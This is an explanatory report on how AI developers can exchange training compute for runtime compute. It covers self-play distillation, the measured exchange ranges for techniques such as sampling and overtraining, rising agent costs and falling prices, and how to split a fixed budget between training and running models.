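After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's count.

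The final network, which had started from random moves, played at the level of a human professional without any search. The loop had used a great deal of runtime compute to make the network itself stronger, but the program still needed search before every move to gain its last 2,000 or so Elo points. The loop stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting which moves the search would choose.

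### The same loop in language models

Reinforcement learning on language models follows a similar pattern, because it makes a model's successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, then with 30 attempts and a perfect verifier it finds a correct answer 96% of the time. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, five attempts are slightly more likely to succeed than 30 were before. If the model never solves the problem, it has no successful attempts to learn from.

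Reinforcement learning on language models only partly resembles AlphaGo Zero's training. It lets a model get the benefit of many attempts from a single attempt, but that attempt is often longer. OpenAI's o1, for example, learned to reason for longer, whereas a fully distilled model would give the same answer without the reasoning.

Training now includes a great deal of runtime compute. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* counts 2N FLOP for writing a token and another 6N for learning from it. Writing the attempts therefore accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the model learns from every attempt once, 84% if the developer keeps only one attempt in 16, and 99% in the example with a million problems. AlphaGo Zero was also close to this extreme, since it ran its network thousands of times to choose each move it later learned from. Writing probably takes a larger share of the time than of the FLOP,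 because a model writes tokens one after another and its chips spend much of that time fetching data from memory.

### Ord's case for lasting gains from runtime compute

Long reasoning at runtime improves one user's answer, and the next user's answer needs the extra compute again. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord argues that developers could avoid this repetition by using the compute during training. In the simpler version, they would have a model write a large amount of good text, then train a new model on it from scratch. For mathematics and programming, the first model would write many proofs and programs and keep those that pass a check. For essays, it could write many drafts, revise them several times and keep the best.

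He sees this as a way around a shortage of good text. The web holds about 30 times as much text as developers used to train a model like GPT-4, but much of it is poor. Court documents show that Meta turned to a library of pirated books because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without them. Used once, synthetic text would mostly let developers go back to training ever larger models.

Repeating the loop could do far more. Each round might take much less time than a new training run from scratch, and the final model would keep its abilities even in short answers. Ord thinks this could lead to very rapid progress, since AI systems would be improving their own general intelligence. He also says it could fail if the gains level off quickly, if each round needs a larger model, or if the process takes too many rounds or years of engineering.

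AlphaGo Zero shows that the loop can go a long way under ideal conditions. The rules of Go determine who wins every game, so a network that overrated its position lost and learned from the loss. Outside mathematics and programming, a language model often has only another model's assessment to learn from. A verifier that accepts wrong answers does more harm in this loop than in ordinary sampling, because training makes those answers more likely in every later attempt. Ord thinks the loop might work only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which would give a system superhuman skill in only some areas.

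The evidence from language models is mixed. xAI used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, and Ord judges that this didn't improve performance much. In the October 2025 version of his argument, he also cites as a reason for doubt that nobody had yet seen a lab use the full loop successfully on language models. He estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains over its predecessor came mostly from longer chains of reasoning, so most of the improvement still required extra compute for every answer.

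In Ord's comparison of o1, o3 and GPT-5, each newer model needed far fewer tokens for the same performance. Successful distillation would produce this result, but so could better algorithms or other training. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1.

Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 finding that models are increasingly small and overtrained is less direct evidence for the argument. He concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, because small models and falling prices make it cheaper to generate the long solutions it needs. But he calls the evidence circumstantial and can't observe the loop itself in his data. A company with hundreds of millions of users would overtrain its models anyway, to serve those users cheaply. The trend therefore shows that the loop has become more affordable, but it gives little evidence of whether developers have made it work.

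## How wide the exchange range is

Each technique for exchanging training and runtime compute works only up to a point. Sampling stops helping when the verifier can't pick out the right answers, and no amount of training text can make up for having too few parameters once a model is below a certain size. The total amount a developer can exchange depends on where each technique stops working and on which techniques work together.

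### The techniques side by side

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the widest range for each technique they studied in 2023.

| Technique | Range in training compute (OOM) | Range in runtime compute (OOM) | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | None |
| Pruning image-recognition networks | About 1 | About 1 | Range grows slightly |
| Tree search in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Range falls to zero near perfect play |
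| Sampling programs, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | None found |
| Sampling programs, every answer checked | 3 | 6 | Range grows |
| Chain of thought | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two numbers in a table row don't always belong to the same trade. In Hex, the 1.6 for search comes from weak play and the 1.6 for training from strong play, so no agent could exchange one for the other. The table gives a single pair for the case where a verifier checks every program, but the amounts vary along the fitted curves. At small scale, 2 OOM of training trades for 3 to 4 OOM of runtime, and near perfect accuracy, 4 OOM trades for 6.

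Villalobos and Atkinson gave no range for chain of thought because they found little data on it, and because people in 2023 either used it or didn't, rather than varying the amount. A later experiment by Snell and colleagues gives one data point, about 1.1 OOM of training compute for 1.3 OOM of runtime compute on easier questions, but the full range could be wider.

Every measured range in the table is between 0.7 and 1.6 OOM, except the one for sampling with unlimited checking. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that a single technique can reduce one kind of compute by about 1 OOM if the other increases by somewhat more than 1 OOM.

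### What happens when a developer combines them

Overtraining reduces the compute for each pass through the model, and tree search changes the number of passes, so in principle a developer can use both in full. Villalobos and Atkinson checked this in Hex by varying both the network's size and the number of nodes it searched. The combined range was close to the sum of the separate ranges.

Villalobos and Atkinson regard Hex as a special case. Tree search and repeated sampling are unlikely to combine well because both add passes. Overtraining and pruning are also unlikely to combine well. A third technique rarely works differently from the first two, so Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit for combinations at about 2 to 3 OOM. They don't expect more than 3 to 4 OOM even with future techniques, if those resemble current ones. For tasks whose solutions are easy to check, however, they think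 a combination might span 6 OOM or more.

For example, adding the table's rows for overtraining and for sampling with ten submissions gives a combined span of 2.2 orders of magnitude of training compute and 2.15 orders of magnitude of runtime compute. The range runs from a small, heavily overtrained model that answers once to a model of the training-optimal size that samples until more samples stop helping.

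Most models start somewhere between those ends, so their developers can use only part of the range in either direction. Villalobos and Atkinson placed GPT-3 and Chinchilla near the middle, because these models were large for their training compute but answered without search or long reasoning. They expected later commercial models to sit nearer the low-runtime end, since a company with many users wants cheap answers. Developers have overtrained their models, as that would suggest, but reasoning models have moved toward the high-runtime end because they write long chains of thought by default. A developer whose model already reasons for thousands of tokens has used part of the range and can't save the same training compute again by turning reasoning on.

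Simple formulas leave out these limits. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that doubling training compute while halving runtime compute leaves performance unchanged, and they set no end to the exchange. Ord's essay for Forethought offers a rule with a less favourable rate:

effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of runtime

Replacing one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute takes about 1.4 OOM (1/0.7) of runtime compute. Ord imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when its user raises runtime compute 10,000-fold. At this rate, that increase is equivalent to 2.8 OOM of training compute, near the top of the 2 to 3 OOM range that Villalobos and Atkinson give for a combination of techniques. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000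 times more runtime compute might waste most of it.

### Three shapes of curve

If the range changes as models improve, that affects any forecast. Villalobos and Atkinson found three patterns, each with a differently shaped equal-capability curve.

The range stays constant when models are still far from perfect performance and the penalties for too little of each kind of compute add up, as in the Chinchilla formula. Suppose a model falls short of perfection by

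T^(−p) + R^(−p)

where T is training compute and R is runtime compute, in suitable units. The exchange rate at any point is then the training penalty divided by the runtime penalty. It passes 6 to 1, the cutoff that Villalobos and Atkinson use, when the training penalty is six sevenths of the total, and it reaches 1 to 6 when that penalty is one seventh. Between those points, the training penalty changes by a factor of 6, so T changes by a factor of 6^(1/p). With p = 0.5 that is a factor of 36, or about 1.6 OOM, however large or small the total shortfall is. A better model therefore has a range of the same width, further up and to the right. Economists call this a function with constant elasticity of substitution.

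The range shrinks near a performance ceiling, as in Hex when neither more training nor more search can add points. Villalobos and Atkinson also list program-writing with limited submissions as an example of this pattern, although in their summary they report no effect of scale there. They have little confidence in either reading because the data cover few orders of magnitude.

In the remaining pattern, the range grows because a better model gains more from each extra sample. Let x and y be the OOM of training and runtime compute above some minimum, and suppose that performance depends on their product, xy. The curve for a given score is then a hyperbola, xy = c, and the exchange rate is y/x. With the same 6 to 1 cutoff, x runs from √(c/6) to √(6c), a width of about 2√c. A curve with c = 1 therefore spans about 2 OOM, and one with c = 4 spans about 4 OOM. The only candidate for this pattern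 that Villalobos and Atkinson found is writing programs with unlimited checked attempts, and even that may eventually level off.

The exchange range on a test can also stay constant at first and then shrink as models approach full marks. Even when training and runtime compute can no longer be traded on an old test, the range may still be wide on a harder one.

### A comparison across published models

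Those estimates predate reasoning models. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for the same exchange in public test results. The team had proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and he wanted to know whether developers could get around the ban by using more runtime compute.

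He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on many models, and training compute from Epoch AI. The main comparison used GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents.

1. He sorted the results for each test into eight bands by number of tokens, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
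2. In each band he averaged the ten highest scores.
3. He repeated this separately for models in each half OOM of training compute, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP.
4. For GPQA Diamond, he read off how many tokens each group needed to reach 70%.

In every half-year of releases examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens followed no consistent trend.

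The plateaus are weaker evidence of a limit than they look, because the points along each curve come from different models. A low score at a very high token count may come from a verbose model, and a better model might still gain from the same budget. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with a verifier, the technique that widened the range most in the 2023 estimates.

His headline exchange rate is 1.4 OOM of runtime compute for 1 OOM of training, but the token counts behind it give only 1.16 OOM. Each group of models spans half an OOM of training compute, so two models from groups labelled one OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. The token-based rate could therefore be from 0.8 to 2.3 OOM per OOM of training.

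Converting tokens to FLOP lowers the central figure to about 0.7 if model size follows the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, or to about 1.0 if the models differ as little in active parameters as OpenAI's gpt-oss pair. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many tokens as models trained with ten times as much compute. His data therefore suggest a rate closer to 1 than to 1.4, with a wide margin of error.

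Release date could bias that rate in either direction. If the models with the most training compute are also the newest, they benefit from better training methods. The older, smaller models then use more tokens than they would with the same methods, which makes training compute look more important than it is. But the best small models may be recent ones trained on the output of much larger models, which would have the opposite effect. Ruiloba Portilla grouped results by training compute and by release date, but he had too few to group them by both at once.

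The two gpt-oss models avoid this problem because OpenAI released them on the same day. The 120-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 20-billion one at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model gained from low to high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one per tenfold increase in tokens. The smaller model would therefore need more than five OOM more tokens to match the gain the larger one gets from one OOM, so runtime compute can substitute for training compute over a narrow range at most. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more.

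The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greatest on the tests that Epoch AI rates as hardest. On harder, longer tasks, the smaller model falls further behind as both models use more tokens, which implies that runtime compute replaces training compute less effectively on those tasks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite at one point. The data are limited, though, because each slope comes from only two settings and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

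### Where extra runtime compute replaces little training, and where it replaces a lot

Factual recall has almost no exchange range. A model that never learned the date of an obscure treaty can reason its way to a likely decade, but longer reasoning won't produce the exact day. Drawing a thousand samples gives many plausible dates and no way to choose among them. Villalobos and Atkinson also exclude very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Looking up the answer can help, but the knowledge then comes from a document, not from the extra computation.

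The range is also near zero when a task requires a skill that the model lacks altogether, as on the hardest questions in the study by Snell and colleagues. If further training teaches the model that skill, runtime compute starts to help.

Villalobos and Atkinson found the widest exchange only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt. There, 5 to 6 OOM of extra runtime compute can save 3 to 4 OOM of training compute. When a task involves reasoning in sequence or splits into easier parts, they expect 2 to 3 OOM of runtime compute to save about 2 OOM of training compute. For sequential reasoning, this estimate was mostly a judgement, because they had no measured curve for chains of thought. For most other language tasks, they estimate that 1 to 2 OOM of runtime compute can save about 1 OOM of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning models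 achieved a gain worth about 1 OOM of training compute with 1.3 to 1.8 OOM more tokens, which fits the estimate for ordinary language tasks.

Ord's essay suggests two signs that runtime compute will help: people do better on the task when they think slowly and methodically, and the task normally takes them a long time. But the time a task takes isn't a sufficient guide. A week of programming may consist of many easy steps and one that the model can't do, and extra tokens will get the model only as far as that step.

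### Token budgets and costs on long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function of how much its user spends. A newer model can reach the same score for less money, which moves the curve of score against spending to the left. It can also reach scores that the older model couldn't reach at any price. If progress only moved the curve to the left, enough runtime compute could always make up for using an older model, and the exchange range would have no limit.

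The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found evidence of both kinds of progress. METR reports that McFadyen and colleagues found that gains between generations came mainly from "greater task reach and reliability" rather than from efficiency. In tests of multi-step cyberattacks, Folkerts and colleagues found that newer models progressed faster early on and also differed in whether they levelled off or kept going.

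For tasks within a model's reach, a larger token budget can greatly raise the success rate. In one set of evaluations, the institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate their *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

Such a curve also depends on how it is measured. METR warns that an agent's score after the first day of a week-long run isn't the same as its score on a one-day budget, because an agent that expects to have a week may plan differently.

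In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined what such budgets cost. He used a METR chart that plots several agents' time horizons against dollars spent, and divided the cost of each task by the hours a human software engineer would need for it. Each agent's hourly cost is lowest at a certain task length. For longer tasks, the total cost rises faster than the length of the task.

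GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer tasks cost about 25 times as much because they were 2.7 times as long and the hourly cost was about 9 times higher near the limit of what the model can do. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour at either length. GPT-5 succeeds on only half of the tasks at its time horizon of about two hours, so a completed two-hour task would cost about $480, before counting the cost of identifying failures.

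Hourly costs rose steeply for other models too. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 where its final plateau began. The hourly cost of OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the cheapest point and near the plateau.

He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR seems to have estimated OpenAI's prices, so OpenAI's models could be several times cheaper than they appear. Some agents also held back their answers until the budget was nearly gone, which makes a model appear to stop improving earlier than it does. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures are out of date, though the steep rise near a model's limit may well persist.

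### Whether capability bought with runtime compute stays expensive

Ord argues that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to use longer outputs, so its gains add to the cost of every task. He expects practical use of agents to lag increasingly behind the longest tasks they can do.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost may be high at first but doesn't stay high. It roughly estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. In Epoch AI's example, the price of a fixed score on FrontierMath fell threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. Prices fall because developers train smaller models to match larger ones, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, and chips and the software that runs models improve. Ord's cost data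 include only models that were the best available at release, so they don't show how cheaply later models did the same tasks.

The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three tests by the cheapest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score at their price, the cost of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of running the best model available on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much runtime compute, the newest result costs ten times as much as the previous one.

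How fast costs fall determines how long a new capability remains too expensive to use. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first manages a task, a 5- to 10-fold yearly decline brings its cost down to the person's in 12 to 17 months. If it costs a hundred times as much, this takes two to three years. Ord's lag therefore keeps growing only if each new capability starts at a higher multiple of the human cost than the one before.

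The estimates of the decline differ widely, partly because they hold different things constant.

| Estimate | Price measured | Yearly fall, with interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Running the test, at a fixed score | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME-style problems | Running the test, at a fixed score | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Running the test, at a fixed score | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) |
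| Zhu | One token, at a fixed level of capability | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for January 2025 to July 2026, of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. The paper estimates how list prices depend on capability across the whole market, then tracks the price per token at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, but it didn't fall from January to July 2026.

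A market-wide average falls more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model. But that explains only part of the gap, because even the lowest price per token among models above the 75th percentile of capability fell only about 2.3-fold a year. Price per token also excludes savings from models that need fewer tokens.

Zhu's estimates of the price of a completed task were too uncertain to show whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the yearly fall at 13-fold. Zhu says that Emberson and Roodman reached this figure by taking the cheapest route to each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's per-task figures cover only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold estimate.

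Part of the decline comes from using more training compute to reduce runtime compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Their definition of better algorithms includes distillation, so a capability that first depended on long reasoning can become cheap to run after extra training.

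They also estimate how much progress came from higher spending. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose at about half the usual rate when the cost of running the test was held fixed. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming. However, adjusting for cost made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, so the estimate of one half depends on which models they include.

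Epoch AI doubts that the fast decline will apply equally to every kind of task. Below some size, a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent regardless of its training, and heavily distilled models seem to do better on tests than in less predictable work. Ord is concerned with long agent tasks, and the closest match in the price data is SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate for that test uses only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold yearly fall.

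## How to split a fixed budget between training models and running them

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between training a model and running it. Within the exchange range, many splits give the same performance, but some need far less total compute. The split that needs the least depends on the exchange rate and, near the ends of the range, on how much people will use the model.

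### The best share for training

Let T be training compute and R the total runtime compute the model will use in its lifetime, over all its answers. Suppose that

output = T^a R^b, with T + R = C

where C is the whole budget, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to each kind of compute. Output can mean the quality of a fixed number of answers or the amount of useful work done. If training gets a share s of the budget, then T = sC and R = (1 − s)C, and the logarithm of output is

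a log s + b log(1 − s) + (a + b) log C.

Only the first two terms depend on s. Moving a little compute from running to training raises the first term at a rate proportional to a/s and lowers the second at a rate proportional to b/(1 − s). At the best split the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = a/(a + b).

If the exponents are equal, training and runtime should each get half the budget. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more runtime compute, then a/b is 1.4 and training should get 1.4/2.4, or 58%, of the budget. The best split doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

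Small errors in the split waste little compute. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a developer who divides the budget evenly needs about 1.4% more compute than the best split would for the same output. When an even split is best, using ten times as much compute for training as for running models, or the reverse, takes 74% more total compute.

The expected number of answers doesn't affect the share either, but it does affect the amounts of compute. With equal exponents, a developer who expects 100 times as many answers of the same quality should use ten times as much training compute and ten times as much total runtime compute. Each answer then takes a tenth as much runtime compute, because the model is better.

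This calculation assumes that the exponents are constant, that compute costs the same for training and running and can move freely between them, and that the developer knows how much people will use the model. The exchange rate also has to be in the same units as the budget. A rate of 1.4 in tokens can be 0.9 in FLOP, which lowers training's share of the budget from 58% to 47%.

### What happens at the ends of the exchange range

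Suppose a model reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ FLOP of training and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, and the developer can multiply either amount by up to 10 and divide the other by the same factor without changing the score. The split that uses the least total compute then depends on how many answers the model will have to produce.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer (FLOP) | Total runtime compute (FLOP) | Training share |
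|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10²² | 99% |
| 100 million | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ | 50% |
| 10 billion | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁶ | 50% |
| 100 trillion | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁸ | 1% |

An even split is best from 100 million answers to a trillion. This range spans four orders of magnitude because training compute and compute per answer can each vary by two. With a million answers, training takes almost the whole budget, since a model with less training couldn't reach the score. With 100 trillion answers, running the model takes almost the whole budget, since further training no longer reduces the compute needed per answer. A real curve bends gradually, so the split would shift towards these extremes instead of jumping.

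Overtraining, which uses extra text to make up for a smaller model, becomes a worse trade as the model shrinks. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, shrinking a model from 50% to 40% of its training-optimal size adds about as many orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute as it saves at runtime. A model in that range therefore suits a developer who expects to use equal amounts of compute for training and running it. Shrinking the model from 30% to 25% adds three times as many OOM as it saves, which is worthwhile only if running the model will take at least about three times as much compute as training it.

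### Erdil's case for similar spending

Ege Erdil argued for Epoch AI in 2024 that developers should spend similar amounts on training models and on running them. He first noted that a year of serving users took roughly as much compute as training a model, which seemed a coincidence because the two could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on something like 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one.

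Erdil explains that when training and running a model take very different amounts of compute, a developer can reduce the total by trading one for the other. In his example, a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) to train a model and 100 zettaFLOP to run it. If the exchange rate is 1 to 1, the developer can train with ten times as much compute and run the model with a tenth as much. Performance stays the same, but the total falls from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

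He takes the 1-to-1 rate from Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, ignoring their qualification that the exchange usually takes somewhat more than one OOM. Then he checks how much the rate matters. If one OOM of training compute replaces two OOM of runtime compute, the share formula assigns two thirds of the budget to training. A developer who splits 300 zettaFLOP evenly could then get the same performance with 283 zettaFLOP by using 0.1 OOM more compute for training and 0.2 OOM less for running the model. Starting from 200 for training and 100 for running, the same change would raise the total to 315.

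Training and running would differ tenfold in compute only if the exchange rate were 10 or 0.1. None of the techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson measured has an average rate close to either value, so the argument is quite robust to errors in the rate, as long as the developer is in the middle of the exchange range.

Erdil correctly notes that the trade doesn't have to work over many orders of magnitude, because the share formula depends only on the local rate at the developer's current position. But this doesn't make equal spending more likely. At the flat end of the curve, the local rate is close to zero, so the formula allocates nearly the whole budget to running the model.

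He thinks the most plausible way for his conclusion to be wrong is that developers use every known method of saving runtime compute and still need most of their compute to run models. New methods could then extend the range again. He gives less weight to other complications, such as memory limits on running models, the falling price of compute (which favours spending later), and developers' imperfect forecasts of demand.

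Errors in forecasting demand have been expensive. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, published by The Decoder in February 2026, reports that demand in 2025 exceeded OpenAI's expectations and the company had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. Although a developer can rent more chips within months, it is too late by then to have trained last year's model for longer.

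### Training once and running many copies

A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and every copy benefits from the same training. Developers can therefore justify using tens of thousands of chips to train a model when each copy needs only a few dozen to run.

Epoch AI argues that this gives AI *increasing returns to scale*, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. The argument has two premises:

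1. With the same model, twice as much runtime compute gives twice as much output, because twice as many copies can work.
2. Cutting training compute by a factor of x leaves output unchanged if runtime compute rises by a factor of x^c. The exponent c is the exchange rate.

The second premise implies that a model trained with T units of compute and run with R units produces the same output as a model trained with one unit and run with R·T^c units. The first premise implies that this output is proportional to R·T^c. Doubling both training and runtime compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, which is 4 when c = 1 and about 5.3 when c = 1.4. Output more than doubles for any exchange rate c above zero.

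Epoch AI's example uses c = 1 and starts with model A, which takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with another 10²⁶ FLOP available to run it.

| Model | Training (10²⁶ FLOP) | Running (10²⁶ FLOP) | Total (10²⁶ FLOP) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model B is the same as A but runs twice as many copies. Model C has twice A's training and produces as much as B with half the runtime compute. Model D combines C's training with B's number of copies, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute. The share formula still applies, so training's best share is c/(1 + c). Dividing a budget of 3 evenly would give an output of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, slightly more than B or C.

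The result holds even if developers can exchange training compute for runtime compute only over a limited range. To get from A to D, a developer can first run four times as many copies of A, which multiplies output by four, and then double training compute and halve runtime compute, which leaves output unchanged. The ratio of runtime to training compute never exceeds 4, and the developer can repeat the same two steps from D. The exchange only has to keep working at these ratios as both amounts grow.

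Increasing returns to compute can't continue forever, because the compute needed for each token would eventually fall below one FLOP, which is impossible. For any task, there is also a level of training beyond which a better model makes no meaningful difference. Past that level, doubling the compute can only double the output.

Twice as many copies do twice as much only when their tasks are separate, as with questions from different users. Copies working on the same research problem may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. Epoch AI also leaves out prices, though a company that sells twice as much of a product may have to lower its price. The formula also doesn't cover the point where a model first learns to do a task and output rises from zero.

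Epoch AI then imagines an economy in which AI makes computer chips, half the chips train models and the other half run them. With c = 1, the chip stock K and accumulated training compute T follow

dK/dt = KT/2 and dT/dt = K/2.

More chips train better models, which speed up chip production. If K and T both start at 1, the equations have an exact solution in which K becomes infinite after about 3.1 units of time. This could not happen in a real economy, and the equations leave out wear on chips, shortages of everything else, and the limits of the range over which training and runtime compute can be traded. They show growth that speeds up for as long as that trade is possible, but give very little indication of how long that would be.

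### How many copies a training cluster can run

When a training run ends, the chips it used are free to run the finished model. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls this the training/inference asymmetry and measures it by the number of AI researchers those chips could run at once.

The usual FLOP counts give an estimate. If training takes t seconds, the cluster does 6ND/t FLOP per second. One copy that writes v tokens per second uses 2Nv. The number of copies is therefore

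(6ND/t)/(2Nv) = 3D/(tv).

The number of copies of a model that its training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs both a larger cluster to train and more compute per copy. If a model is trained for 90 days on 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used for Chinchilla, its cluster can then run about 15,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, the number is about 165,000. Running those copies for another 90 days uses as much compute as training did, so an even split of the budget means running the model on its training cluster for as long as training took.

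Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, using 100 times as much training compute means training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If training takes the same time, the new cluster must be 100 times as powerful, so it can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old one. Overtraining increases the number of copies further, because it uses the same compute to train a smaller model on more text.

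These figures are upper limits, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) modelled both computation and memory access for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and calibrated the results against 111 test runs of its predecessor. It estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 500 million tokens per second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, or 20 billion for requests with 8,000. If each copy of the model generates 35 tokens per second, that is enough for 14 million or 570 million copies respectively. An AI worker that has to keep track of a long task can therefore need far more chip time than the simple formula suggests.

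In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla concluded for Epoch AI that OpenAI had enough runtime compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

### Choosing a model's size with its samples in mind

The share formula doesn't determine what kind of model to train. A developer who plans to sample many answers per question might want a different model from one who needs a single good answer. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues published Train-to-Test scaling laws for choosing the number of parameters N, training tokens D and samples k together.

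Training takes 6ND FLOP, and writing one token of each of k answers takes 2Nk. Roberts and colleagues fix a separate limit for each, so their laws find the best model for a given pair of budgets and don't decide how to divide compute between them. One version adds a third penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L measures failure on a task, and the new term shrinks as the model makes more attempts. With a runtime limit of S FLOP, a model of size N can make k = S/(2N) attempts, so the new term becomes G(2N/S)^γ. A larger model gets fewer attempts, a disadvantage that the Chinchilla formula leaves out. The best size is therefore smaller, and the compute saved goes into more training text. Another version predicts pass@k directly and allows for some questions being harder than others.

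Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. An earlier study supplied 85 of them, and the other 21 were new models trained on much more text than usual. The eight tests covered simple knowledge, reasoning and language understanding. At every level of training compute, both versions favoured smaller models with more text and more samples than the Chinchilla rule does.

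They also compared actual models with equal budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token at runtime. The table gives the success rate, counting a success if any sample succeeds, with the model's size in parentheses.

| Test | Best overtrained model | Best model under Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
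| Arithmetic in several steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |

At these budgets, the 37-million-parameter model trains on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and gets 27 attempts. The 901-million-parameter model gets one attempt and trains on only about five tokens per parameter, well below the usual 20, so it may be a weak comparison. But the 455-million-parameter model trains on almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, and it also did clearly worse than the 37-million-parameter model.

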